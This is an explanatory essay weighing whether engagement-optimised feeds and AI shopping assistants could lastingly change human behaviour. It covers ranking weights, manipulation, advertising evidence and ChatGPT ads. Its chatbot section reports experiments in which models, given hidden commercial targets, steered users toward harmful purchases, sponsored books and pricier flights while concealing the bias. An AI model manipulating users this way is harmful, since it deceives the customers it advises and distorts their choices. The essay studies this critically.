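# Whether AI Could Irreversibly Shape Human Behaviour and Threaten Humanity: The Case For and Against

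## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Software now selects much of what people read, watch and buy. The most familiar kind is the recommender system, which chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Chatbots now also give advice and suggest products. The companies behind these systems generally earn more when people stay longer, return more often or buy more, and critics have long worried about how that incentive affects users.

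In its mild form the worry is that feeds waste people's time and sell them things they later regret. In its strong form it is that AI systems optimised to hold attention, persuade and sell could change human behaviour in lasting ways, perhaps so far that people lose the ability to correct course. Anyone who asserts the strong form is asserting five things, each of which builds on the ones before it:

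1. A system maximises a proxy objective, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what its users or designers want.
2. This changes how people behave, beyond merely predicting what they would have done anyway.
3. The change is large across a whole population.
4. The change persists after exposure to the system ends.
5. The change weakens the means by which people would correct it.

A threat to humanity requires all five links in this chain, but the start of it is enough to cause harm. If a feed detects that a recovering gambler lingers on betting videos and shows him more of them, and he starts betting again, he has lost his money whether or not the same thing happens to anyone else.

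Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Nobody knows the real figures, and one link may well make another more likely (a system that reaches everybody is also hard to switch off). Still, strong evidence that online feeds maximise clicks leaves most of the strong claim unproven, and a tiny average effect across a population doesn't rule out harm to some people.

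### How a feed ranks posts

The proxy objective is the best documented part of the chain. A platform's managers may care about revenue, loyal users or even the quality of public debate, but, as Narayanan points out, nobody has a good way to connect those goals to the choice of which post to show a person next. Platforms use engagement instead, because it gives the software feedback on every item. The term covers recorded user activity such as clicks, likes, comments and return visits. It also covers watch time and the time a user spends on a post, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) lists as continuous measures.

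Ranking begins with a cheap search that cuts the platform's whole stock of posts down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The simulated ranker in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026), for instance, merges recent posts from the user's network, posts popular across the whole platform and posts favoured by people with similar tastes, then drops the duplicates. On a commercial platform, a model next estimates the probability that this user will like each candidate, comment on it, share it and so on. It does this mostly from behaviour, by looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. The software then adds the probabilities up, multiplying each by a weight that the company has chosen:

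$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(u,p)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $p$ is the post, $P_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is that action's weight. Posts appear roughly in order of score, after adjustments that, for example, keep one author from filling the screen.

On a hypothetical platform, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30. The same user has a 5% chance of liking an angry political post and a 6% chance of commenting on it, so that post scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.65 and appears first. The angry post ranks above the photo without any engineer having to decide that it should. The order depends on the weight given to comments. The two posts tie at a weight of 3, and the photo ranks first at any lower weight.

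Facebook's real weights have been in this range and beyond it. In 2018 the company introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family. According to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the score gave resharing a post 30 times the weight of liking it. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second attempt backfired too, since divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he says that nobody can know without more documents.

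Kumari (2026), in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported that X, formerly Twitter, had released its ranking code in August along with the parameters that weigh different signals. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through that code, counts about sixty predictions per post and finds a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the same one-to-ten ratio as in the invented example. It also corrects the common misreading that these weights make one actual reply worth ten actual likes. The weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of likes or replies a post already has, and rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the ranking.

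These numbers change often. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported that Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, acknowledged in August 2026 that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait". He said X had responded by boosting replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, though JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the base weight of 5, which quadruples it. By October X was moving towards predicted reading time, a different proxy with a similar weakness. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (2026) observed that an outrageous claim can hold attention just as well as a useful explanation.

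The predictions are not very good for any one person. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, both lower than the percentages in the worked example. This counts against the popular idea that algorithms know people better than they know themselves. Narayanan thinks the systems are accurate in the aggregate, at predicting what will be popular with large numbers of people, and that this accuracy makes them powerful and dangerous.

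None of this shows that a feed changes anyone. A user who sees the angry post first may have been angry already. The claim requires evidence of a preference shift, meaning a change in what a person wants or chooses that is caused by exposure to the system, and a description of the feed can't provide that. *Value misalignment of X's feed algorithm*, a 2026 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, compared posts in the feeds of 715 American users, collected in September and October 2024, with the values those users said they held. According to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X*, the algorithm tended to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values, and replies had an outsized influence although they made up only 6.8% of interactions. The study was observational. It is decent evidence of what the algorithm showed users, but it leaves open whether anyone's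 values changed.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Some influence is welcome, such as ordinary persuasion, which gives a person reasons or evidence to weigh, as when a doctor shows a patient the results of a trial. Manipulation bypasses a person's deliberation or exploits weaknesses in it, though scholars disagree about where it begins. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, defines it as influence that does not respect its victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", and this is the definition legal writers cite most readily. In his earlier *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he counted a statement or action as manipulative if it did not "sufficiently" engage or appeal to that capacity, which makes manipulation a matter of degree.

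The main rival definition, which equates manipulation with trickery or covert influence, is the standard one, as Sunstein himself says in Harvard Gazette's *Lately, my algorithm is trash* (2026). The two definitions differ on a shopping page with a clock counting down to the end of a discount, if the discount really does end when the clock runs out and every shopper knows why the clock is there. The page hides nothing and states nothing false, so it isn't manipulative on the rival definition. It may well be on Sunstein's, because it works by rushing people who would otherwise have stopped to think.

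Feeds raise the same difficulty, and there may also be nobody doing the tricking. Companies employ psychologists, but Narayanan reports that very little human insight into what hooks people goes into the ranking itself, which mainly searches for patterns in behaviour. Those patterns depend on which behaviour the company records. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more views. Views and swipes are quick, half-automatic reactions, so a system that learns from them will tend to serve impulse over judgement, whatever its designers intended. Sunstein likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one finds him a new book on constitutional law, but he objects when they exploit a lack of information or a bias such as short-sightedness.

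The five-link chain does not mention manipulation, and a population could in principle change its behaviour because a machine gave it good arguments. Whether a system persuaded people with arguments or manipulated them matters most for the link about correction. People who changed their minds for a reason can change them back if that reason turns out to be wrong. This is harder for people whose deliberation the system bypassed, because they have fewer reasons to re-examine. Experiments rarely separate the two cases, since questionnaires show that an opinion changed but not how. One partial remedy is to tell participants afterwards exactly how the influence worked and ask whether they still endorse the change.

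### Persistence, irreversibility and lock-in

An effect persists if it remains for a measured time after its cause has gone. If a man deletes a video app in January and still reaches for his phone in April whenever he has to queue, the habit has persisted for three months. It may fade by the summer, and he could probably break it sooner if he tried.

A change is irreversible if people could not undo it with any feasible effort, even if they wanted to. An unrecorded language, for example, cannot be recovered once its last speaker dies. Most changes in behaviour are much easier to undo. If a generation stops learning to navigate without a phone, people can still relearn the skill, with some effort, from books and the few enthusiasts who keep it up. However long a change lasts, its persistence cannot prove that it is irreversible, because one successful reversal would refute the claim.

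Lock-in is a state that persists because it weakens the forces that would change it. For example, if a town's residents switch from the local newspaper to a feed and the paper closes, the town loses the reporters who would have investigated the harm done by the switch. The loss is reversible, since anyone with enough money could found another paper, but the people best placed to argue for reversing it are gone. The last link in the chain is a claim of lock-in, which is how a change that people could easily undo this year might become one they never undo.

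### How to read the evidence

People who scroll for five hours a day already differed from people who scroll for ten minutes before they opened the app, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of scrolling. Loneliness, for example, may be a cause of scrolling as well as a result. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who receives the feed, advertisement or chatbot, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else. A later difference larger than chance would produce is then an effect of the treatment.

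Researchers often report the size of that difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure the ordinary spread of the outcome among people:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean of treated group}-\text{mean of control group}}{\text{standard deviation of the outcome}}$$

If people's ratings of a political party on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation (SD) of 20, a shift of two points is an effect of 0.1 SD. For outcomes with a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of that size moves a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same person to about the 69th.

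A small average effect can still put many more people above a clinical threshold. If an influence raised everyone's anxiety by 0.05 SD, and people needed treatment at 2 SD above the original average, the share needing treatment would rise from about 2.3% to 2.6%, or some 280,000 more people in a population of 100 million. This assumes that everyone shifts equally. If the effect falls on a vulnerable minority, the same average means a larger change for them.

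Effects on yes-or-no outcomes are usually measured in percentage points. If the share of people buying a product rises from 10% to 12%, that is an increase of two percentage points but also a 20% increase, so it helps to check which figure a headline uses.

A confidence interval shows how precisely an experiment has estimated an effect. If researchers ran the same study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval extends about 0.09 SD on either side of the estimate; with 10,000 in each group, about 0.03 SD. So an experiment on 2,000 people that finds "no significant effect" may still be compatible with the 0.05 SD effect in the anxiety example. Such a result is evidence that the average effect is small if the interval around zero is narrow, but a wide interval mostly shows that the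 study was too small to tell.

The length of an experiment also matters. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over the course of a year, so a short experiment would have got the direction of the long-term effect wrong. But running an experiment for longer doesn't show whether an effect would outlast its cause. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and that the effects remained over months or years, but the users were still on the chronological feed during that time.

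To test whether an effect persists, researchers have to measure both groups when the exposure ends, return everyone to the same conditions, and measure again later. If the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.20 SD to 0.05 SD over three months, a quarter of the effect has lasted that long. Researchers also need to track who drops out, because a follow-up that reaches only the contented participants will be misleading. It helps to test the change in both directions, as one experiment on X did by moving some users onto the algorithmic feed and others off it. In deactivation studies, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform and compare them with users who stay, to see what recovers once the exposure stops.

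### Three levels of threat

Randomised experiments work best for testing threats to a person's welfare, such as lost sleep, lost money, low mood, or hours they would rather have spent elsewhere. The person who receives the treatment also bears the harm, so comparing people with and without the treatment measures that harm.

Threats to a society's institutions are harder to detect. Over decades or centuries, science and journalism have developed ways of sorting good work from bad, such as peer review and standards of fairness. Narayanan argues that feeds reward qualities unrelated to these standards and so weaken the institutions, most visibly in news. An ordinary platform experiment would miss this. If a feed degrades an election, the control group lives under the resulting government too, so the measured difference between the groups may be zero however great the damage. Researchers can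 compare regions or countries that adopted a technology at different times, but these places differ in many other ways, so the answers are less certain.

The most serious version of the claim is that humanity could lose control of its own future. This includes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps. Experiments can provide evidence about the earlier links, but they can't show whether humanity could still correct course, because there is no second humanity to use as a control group. That evidence has to come from arguments about mechanisms and from smaller cases in which users, courts or governments have tried to undo a change.

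## Advertising and selling, from the 1950s to AI shopping assistants

People feared that sellers could bypass buyers' judgement long before recommender systems existed. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), the American journalist Vance Packard reported that advertising agencies had hired psychologists to find out what shoppers wanted but would not admit. Practitioners of this "motivational research" interviewed people at length to find hidden anxieties and desires, then advised clients on how to appeal to them. The book became a bestseller, but much of Packard's evidence that the methods worked came from the people who sold them.

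The most famous experiment of the period had the same weakness. In September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, told reporters that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen of a New Jersey cinema, too briefly for anyone to notice. He claimed that popcorn sales rose by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18% over six weeks, but he released no data. The following year Canada's public broadcaster tried the technique on television, flashing "Phone now" hundreds of times during one programme. Calls did not rise, but many of the viewers who wrote in to guess the message reported feeling hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had read about Vicary's experiment. In 1962 Vicary admitted to the trade magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything.

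Subliminal messages may still have some effect. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Johan Karremans and his colleagues flashed the name of a brand of iced tea at students and found that it made them more likely to choose that brand, but only if they were already thirsty. The message influenced how the students satisfied a want they already had. The strong claim about AI requires changing what people want over years, which is much harder than moving a purchase from one brand to another.

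In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers use advertising to create the wants their goods satisfy, so satisfying those wants proves little about human welfare. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that hardly anyone is born wanting novels or music. People learn nearly all their wants from the society around them, he argued, and no single producer determines the result, because each competes with all the others for attention. Hayek's reply is a good one, but it depends on many influences competing, so it would be weaker if one AI assistant advised a billion people on everything they bought.

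### The poor record of technology panics

Comic books, radio and television each caused alarm. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, opens *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with a 1941 paper that classed more than half of a group of American children as severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In the cycle she describes, a new technology alarms the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch. By the time they have decent evidence, the public is worrying about the next technology.

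Sceptics infer that today's fears will probably fade too. This is a reasonable starting point, and a reason to doubt confident predictions about young people's minds. But Orben mainly criticises the research for being slow and repetitive, and unproven fears may still be justified. Society survived earlier media, but some of them did have large effects. The economist Matthew Gentzkow compared American counties that received television in different years, and estimated in 2006 that television accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in voter turnout since the 1950s.

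A different reply is that earlier mass media did not learn from each person or respond to them. Every viewer in a region saw the same television commercial, whatever their objections. A chatbot can ask why a customer is hesitating and respond to the answer. An opinion article in Gulf Times adds that the chatbot risks nothing by trying to persuade the customer, who has very little chance of persuading it.

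Door-to-door salesmen talked with customers long before AI shopping assistants did, and they adapted their pitch to the person on the doorstep. American regulators in the 1970s thought them effective enough to give their customers three days to cancel. This precedent makes an assistant's ability to reply less novel, but it also suggests that conversational selling can work well enough to need special rules. Door-to-door selling was also limited in scale, because no company could afford to send a salesman to a billion homes every week.

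### Zuboff on predicting and modifying behaviour

The best-known modern successor to Packard's argument is *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) by Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. She argues that internet companies collect far more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, turn the surplus into predictions of what people will do, and sell these to advertisers. Advertisers pay more for reliable predictions, and the most reliable way to predict behaviour is to influence it, so competition pushes the companies towards modifying it. One of her examples is the phone game Pokémon Go, whose developer charged businesses for the players the game brought to their premises.

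Her argument explains why companies would want to go from predicting behaviour to changing it, the second link in the chain, but not whether they succeed. The motive is also less clear than it looks, because a company can earn money by taking credit for sales that would have happened anyway.

Suppose 10% of a shop's regular customers would buy something this week without seeing an ad, and 10.1% would buy after seeing one. Among strangers, the figures are 1% and 2%. An ad shown to a stranger therefore causes ten times as many extra sales as an ad shown to a regular. Software that targets the people most likely to buy after seeing an ad will still choose the regulars, because 10.1% is more than 2%. The shop's reports will show many sales to people who saw the ads, but almost all of those people would have bought anyway. Cory Doctorow, a writer and activist, made a related objection in 2020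 when he argued that Zuboff too readily believes the advertising industry's boasts about its own powers.

### What advertising does when someone measures it

eBay turned out to have roughly this problem. In 2012 the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis worked with the company on a series of experiments with its search advertising. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks arrived through the ordinary search results instead. The researchers then switched off its other Google search ads in about 30% of American regional markets. Sales there barely fell. They put the short-run return on this advertising at −63%, where simple correlations between spending and sales had implied returns above 1,000%. The ads did bring in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on people who already shopped at eBay.

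An unknown shop might get more from the same ads. The experiment measured where people bought over a couple of months and did not test whether ads made anybody want more things.

Advertisers rarely find out what their ads achieve, and Randall Lewis and Justin Rao explained why in 2015, using 25 large field experiments. Purchases vary enormously from person to person. In their typical retail case, the average customer spends \$7 during the campaign, with a standard deviation of \$75, and the campaign costs \$0.14 per person. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, a 25% return requires \$0.35 of extra sales per person, an effect of less than 0.005 SD. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is about:

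$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{2.8\times 75}{0.35}\right)^2 = 720{,}000$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of purchases and $\delta$ is the effect the advertiser hopes to detect. Breaking even requires \$0.28 of extra sales. To tell a 25% return from breaking even, the advertiser has to detect a difference of \$0.07, which requires 18 million people per group.

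Because of this arithmetic, a trial of a few thousand shoppers that finds no effect is very weak evidence about whether an ad pays. An effect far too small for any shopper to notice can also make a company rich, so the size of the advertising industry is poor evidence that it controls anyone. Television ads appear to be similarly weak. In a 2021 study of 288 consumer brands, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated that doubling a typical brand's television advertising would raise its sales by only about 1%. Their study, too, measured which brand people bought.

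Better targeting might do more. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported three field experiments on Facebook in which they matched ads to users' personalities, inferred from the pages they liked. In one experiment, extraverts and introverts each saw either a lively or a quieter ad for beauty products. Matched ads produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But the beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to only 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched groups were equal in size, a 50% advantage amounts to about five extra purchases per 100,000 women.

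Even that estimate is doubtful. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018 that Facebook's software chose which users in each audience saw each ad, partly by predicting who would respond. The women who saw matched ads may therefore have differed beforehand from those who saw mismatched ones. The study is still some evidence that personality matters to clicks and immediate purchases, but it did not examine whether anyone's tastes changed.

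Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made this kind of targeting notorious. The researcher Aleksandr Kogan built a personality quiz that a few hundred thousand Facebook users installed, and it gave him data on them and their friends, up to 87 million people in all. The company boasted of using such profiles to move voters. In 2020 the British data regulator reported that the company's methods were mostly standard commercial ones and that its own staff had privately doubted their accuracy. No experiment has shown that the personality profiles changed votes, and the claims of mass mind control again came largely from people who were selling persuasion. The breach of privacy was real, however, and American regulators fined Facebook \$5 billion in 2019.

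### Chatbots that sell

Nearly all of this evidence concerns messages that people can ignore. A shopping assistant is harder to ignore because the customer has asked for its advice, and recent experiments find effects in a different range. (Chatbots that argue about politics raise related questions, but the stakes and the evidence differ.)

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions to make with a chatbot's help. About half dealt with purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or a website for clothes) and the rest with emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and one with a low initial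 price but a costly subscription.

Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, then a leading model, and had the participant's personality scores. The researchers told one version only to help. They gave a second version a hidden target, with 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third had the same target plus a list of psychological tactics, such as false urgency and guilt.

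| Chatbot | Shifted to a harmful purchase | Shifted to a harmful emotional response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden target | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden target and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the detailed results; the paper's abstract gives slightly different ones for purchases. They include people who moved from one harmful option to another, so they overstate how many gave up a good choice. Still, the gaps between the helpful and manipulative versions are large. The list of tactics added almost nothing, apparently because the model could devise its own. Sabour and colleagues also suggest that agents not designed to manipulate could do this kind of harm, but their experiment can't support that, because they explicitly told both manipulative versions to manipulate.

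The experiment's main weakness is that participants had nothing at stake. The products had no brand names, the problems belonged to imaginary users, and participants lost no money by following bad advice. The experiment measured a choice in the minutes after a conversation and did not follow up.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a situation closer to real shopping. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others talked to one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if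 so, which books the system had promoted.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

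The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named as sponsored that really were, and it is zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Conversation alone made little difference. The effect came from instructing the models to persuade, and all five were about equally persuasive.

Labels and an advance warning reduced the effect by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one, so labels may help somewhat. The two figures being compared come from separate rounds of the experiment, a few weeks apart. The result does show that, at least for these books, a label alone does not make people choose as they would from a neutral list.

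The models rarely lied outright. Their praise for sponsored books was an average of 67 words longer, and they attached caveats to the alternatives. Those caveats were the tactic most strongly associated with the choice of a sponsored book, but the researchers did not vary the tactics at random, so they can't say which one caused the choice. An assistant that does this while letting a customer believe it is impartial is manipulating the customer under either of the main definitions, because it hides what it is doing and distorts the customer's comparison.

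Participants could then keep their book or take \$1 instead, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced them. It may instead mean that participants didn't care much about the books. Between 61% and 70% of each group chose the dollar, although the books in the catalogue had an average price of \$7.40, and people are presumably easier to steer when they are nearly indifferent.

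The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had influenced them, which is some evidence that they endorsed the choice. But the study took a median of 11 minutes and measured only which book existing e-book readers chose, with no long-term follow-up on their reading.

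Commercial models readily follow this sort of instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator. It also found that a short request from the user, such as asking for a table of the options, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two from OpenAI. But people have to suspect something before they defend themselves, and only 22.3% of those exposed to Salvi's openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

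### How advertising in ChatGPT works

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and he had described advertising as a last resort, according to Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025). OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the ad business was earning \$1 billion a year at its current rate. By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

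Only ChatGPT's Free and Go plans carry ads, not Plus, Pro or Enterprise, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The software chooses ads by their expected relevance and results. OpenAI's guidance for advertisers says it considers signals such as the topic and apparent intent of the conversation, and advertisers' hints about where their products might fit. Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* gives the example of someone discussing meals for a first marathon, who might see an ad for grocery delivery. Advertisers pay for views or clicks, and OpenAI suggests a starting maximum of \$3 to \$5 per click.

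Unless a user turns personalisation off, the system may also draw on other chats. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The company says it doesn't share conversations with advertisers. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, restrict ads in what the company calls sensitive user contexts, because conversations with ChatGPT can be personal.

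OpenAI's most important promise, set out in principles it published before the launch, is to keep advertising out of ChatGPT's answers. Ads are to be separate and labelled, and are not to influence what ChatGPT recommends. If OpenAI keeps this promise, its standard ads are much more like the placement conditions in the e-book experiment, which hardly influenced anyone, than like the persuasive ones. But outsiders would find a breach hard to detect. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations that used 117 questions from real users, notes that chatbots often name different products when someone repeats a question. Auditors would need many repetitions to tell a small commercial bias from this ordinary variation.

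The labels have also become less obvious. According to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*, the early ads sat in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, whereas the latest have no box, and the label is off to one side. OpenAI says people shouldn't have to guess what is an ad. In March, a few weeks into a pilot, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) claimed that ads had had no impact on the company's own measures of consumer trust.

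A newer format is closer to the persuasive chatbots in the experiments. In September OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent representing the business. Businesses can also publish the same kind of agent for free. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that OpenAI builds the agent from a company's instructions and product list and keeps the transcripts, while the company sees only the general themes.

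The user has at least clicked on an ad and can see who the agent works for. In Salvi's experiment the chatbot posed as a general adviser, so its 61% shouldn't be assumed to hold for an agent that openly works for a shop. Customers have some practice in being sceptical of shop assistants, but nobody has yet published a good experiment on whether they are also sceptical of a fluent AI one inside the app that helps with their tax return.

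So far, the commercial results don't suggest irresistible persuasion. More than 100,000 advertisers had tried the platform, but research cited by AdExchanger found about 60,000 active in early October. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reported doubts about whether clicks were turning into sales. Those doubts may also be wrong, because such returns are hard to measure.

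Rivals have made different choices about advertising. In May 2025, Google extended ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, to desktop computers, and by that December it had extended them to eleven more countries. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep ads out of Claude.

### From one purchase to lasting wants

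Brand preferences can last for decades. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow studied Americans who had moved between states, and reported in 2012 that about 60% of the difference in brand purchases between the old state and the new one disappeared soon after the move. The rest faded over decades, and experiences from 50 years earlier still had a detectable effect on what people bought.

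That is strong evidence that preferences persist, but this persistence is fairly harmless, because anyone could reverse the preference by buying a different brand. The movers' preferences also came from everything they had encountered at home, including what their parents bought and what the shops stocked, so advertising explains only part of the effect.

Tobacco companies long argued that their advertising only moved smokers between brands. In 2000 the economists Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive advertising bans reduced smoking, while partial bans had little effect. Because the study measured total smoking across all brands, it suggests that advertising can sustain demand for a product as a whole, at least if it is addictive. But the study was observational, and countries that ban advertising may differ in other ways.

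No published experiment on AI shopping assistants has measured anything comparable. In the longest trial on hand, described in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer randomised 44,000 customers over two months in 2023 to test a chatbot that answered questions before a sale. A trial like that can show whether a chatbot sells more, but not whether customers later want more or merely bought sooner what they would have bought anyway.

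A single bad choice can also do lasting damage without changing what anyone wants. The subscription in Sabour's experiment, for example, would have charged its buyer every month. Testing the larger fear, that AI selling lastingly changes what people want, would require a randomised trial that shows some people ads or sponsored agents for a year and compares their later purchases with everyone else's. OpenAI is well placed to run one because its ads reach only about 43% of eligible users in the United States, according to an estimate in Digiday's report. The company already leaves many people without ads and would mainly have to choose those people at random.

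## Compulsive use and mental health

A company that depends on advertising also has to hold people's attention. In a 1971 paper, Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, observed that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon was thinking of managers with more reports than they could read, and he wanted computers to filter the information for them. Recommender systems do this filtering, but for companies that compete for people's time. Writers now call that competition the attention economy.

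Tristan Harris, then a product manager at Google, brought this worry into the industry in February 2013, when he sent a few colleagues a slide deck urging the company to minimise distraction and respect users' attention. Thousands of employees read it, and Google made him its design ethicist, but he later complained that its products hardly changed. After leaving, he became the central figure of *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix documentary in which former employees of technology companies describe how they built products to hook people. Facebook called the film sensationalist and replied that one change to its ranking had cut use by 50 million hours a day. The former employees are good witnesses to what their companies intended, but it takes experiments to find out whether the products worked as intended and whether they hurt anyone.

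### Features that keep people scrolling

Critics usually blame compulsive use on four features. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, so there is no natural moment to stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer prevents it. Notifications bring people back after they have left. The fourth is unpredictable reward. A user who refreshes a feed sometimes finds something wonderful but usually doesn't. In the 1950s the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner showed that pigeons peck fast and persistently when food arrives after an unpredictable number of pecks, and slot machines pay out on a similar schedule.

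There is little evidence on how much time each feature adds. The most direct test is of autoplay. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had some of 76 American Netflix users turn it off, and those users watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The sample was small and Netflix sells subscriptions, so the size of the effect on YouTube or TikTok could be quite different.

The best evidence on notifications is still Facebook's finding that sending more of them backfired over a year. Turning them off may not help much. In a Dutch study, people asked to disable notifications for a week did not reduce their screen time, perhaps because they checked their phones anyway.

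Björn Lindström and colleagues reported in 2021 that people posted again sooner when likes arrived at a higher rate, both in records of over a million posts and in an online experiment. However, they varied how many likes people received, while the slot-machine theory is about rewards arriving unpredictably. No good public experiment separates the effect of infinite scroll, the most notorious of the four, from the effect of the posts people are scrolling through, though platforms could run one in a week and probably have.

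Even a perfect measurement of time spent on a platform would not show whether the use is compulsive, because people may be glad of the extra time. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by three economists (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), counts a feature as addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature that makes people want to allow themselves more time is merely engaging. Both kinds raise the same engagement figures. The economists want more research on the distinction. Courts now need the distinction too, because a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 over the design of their platforms.

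### Two selves sharing one user

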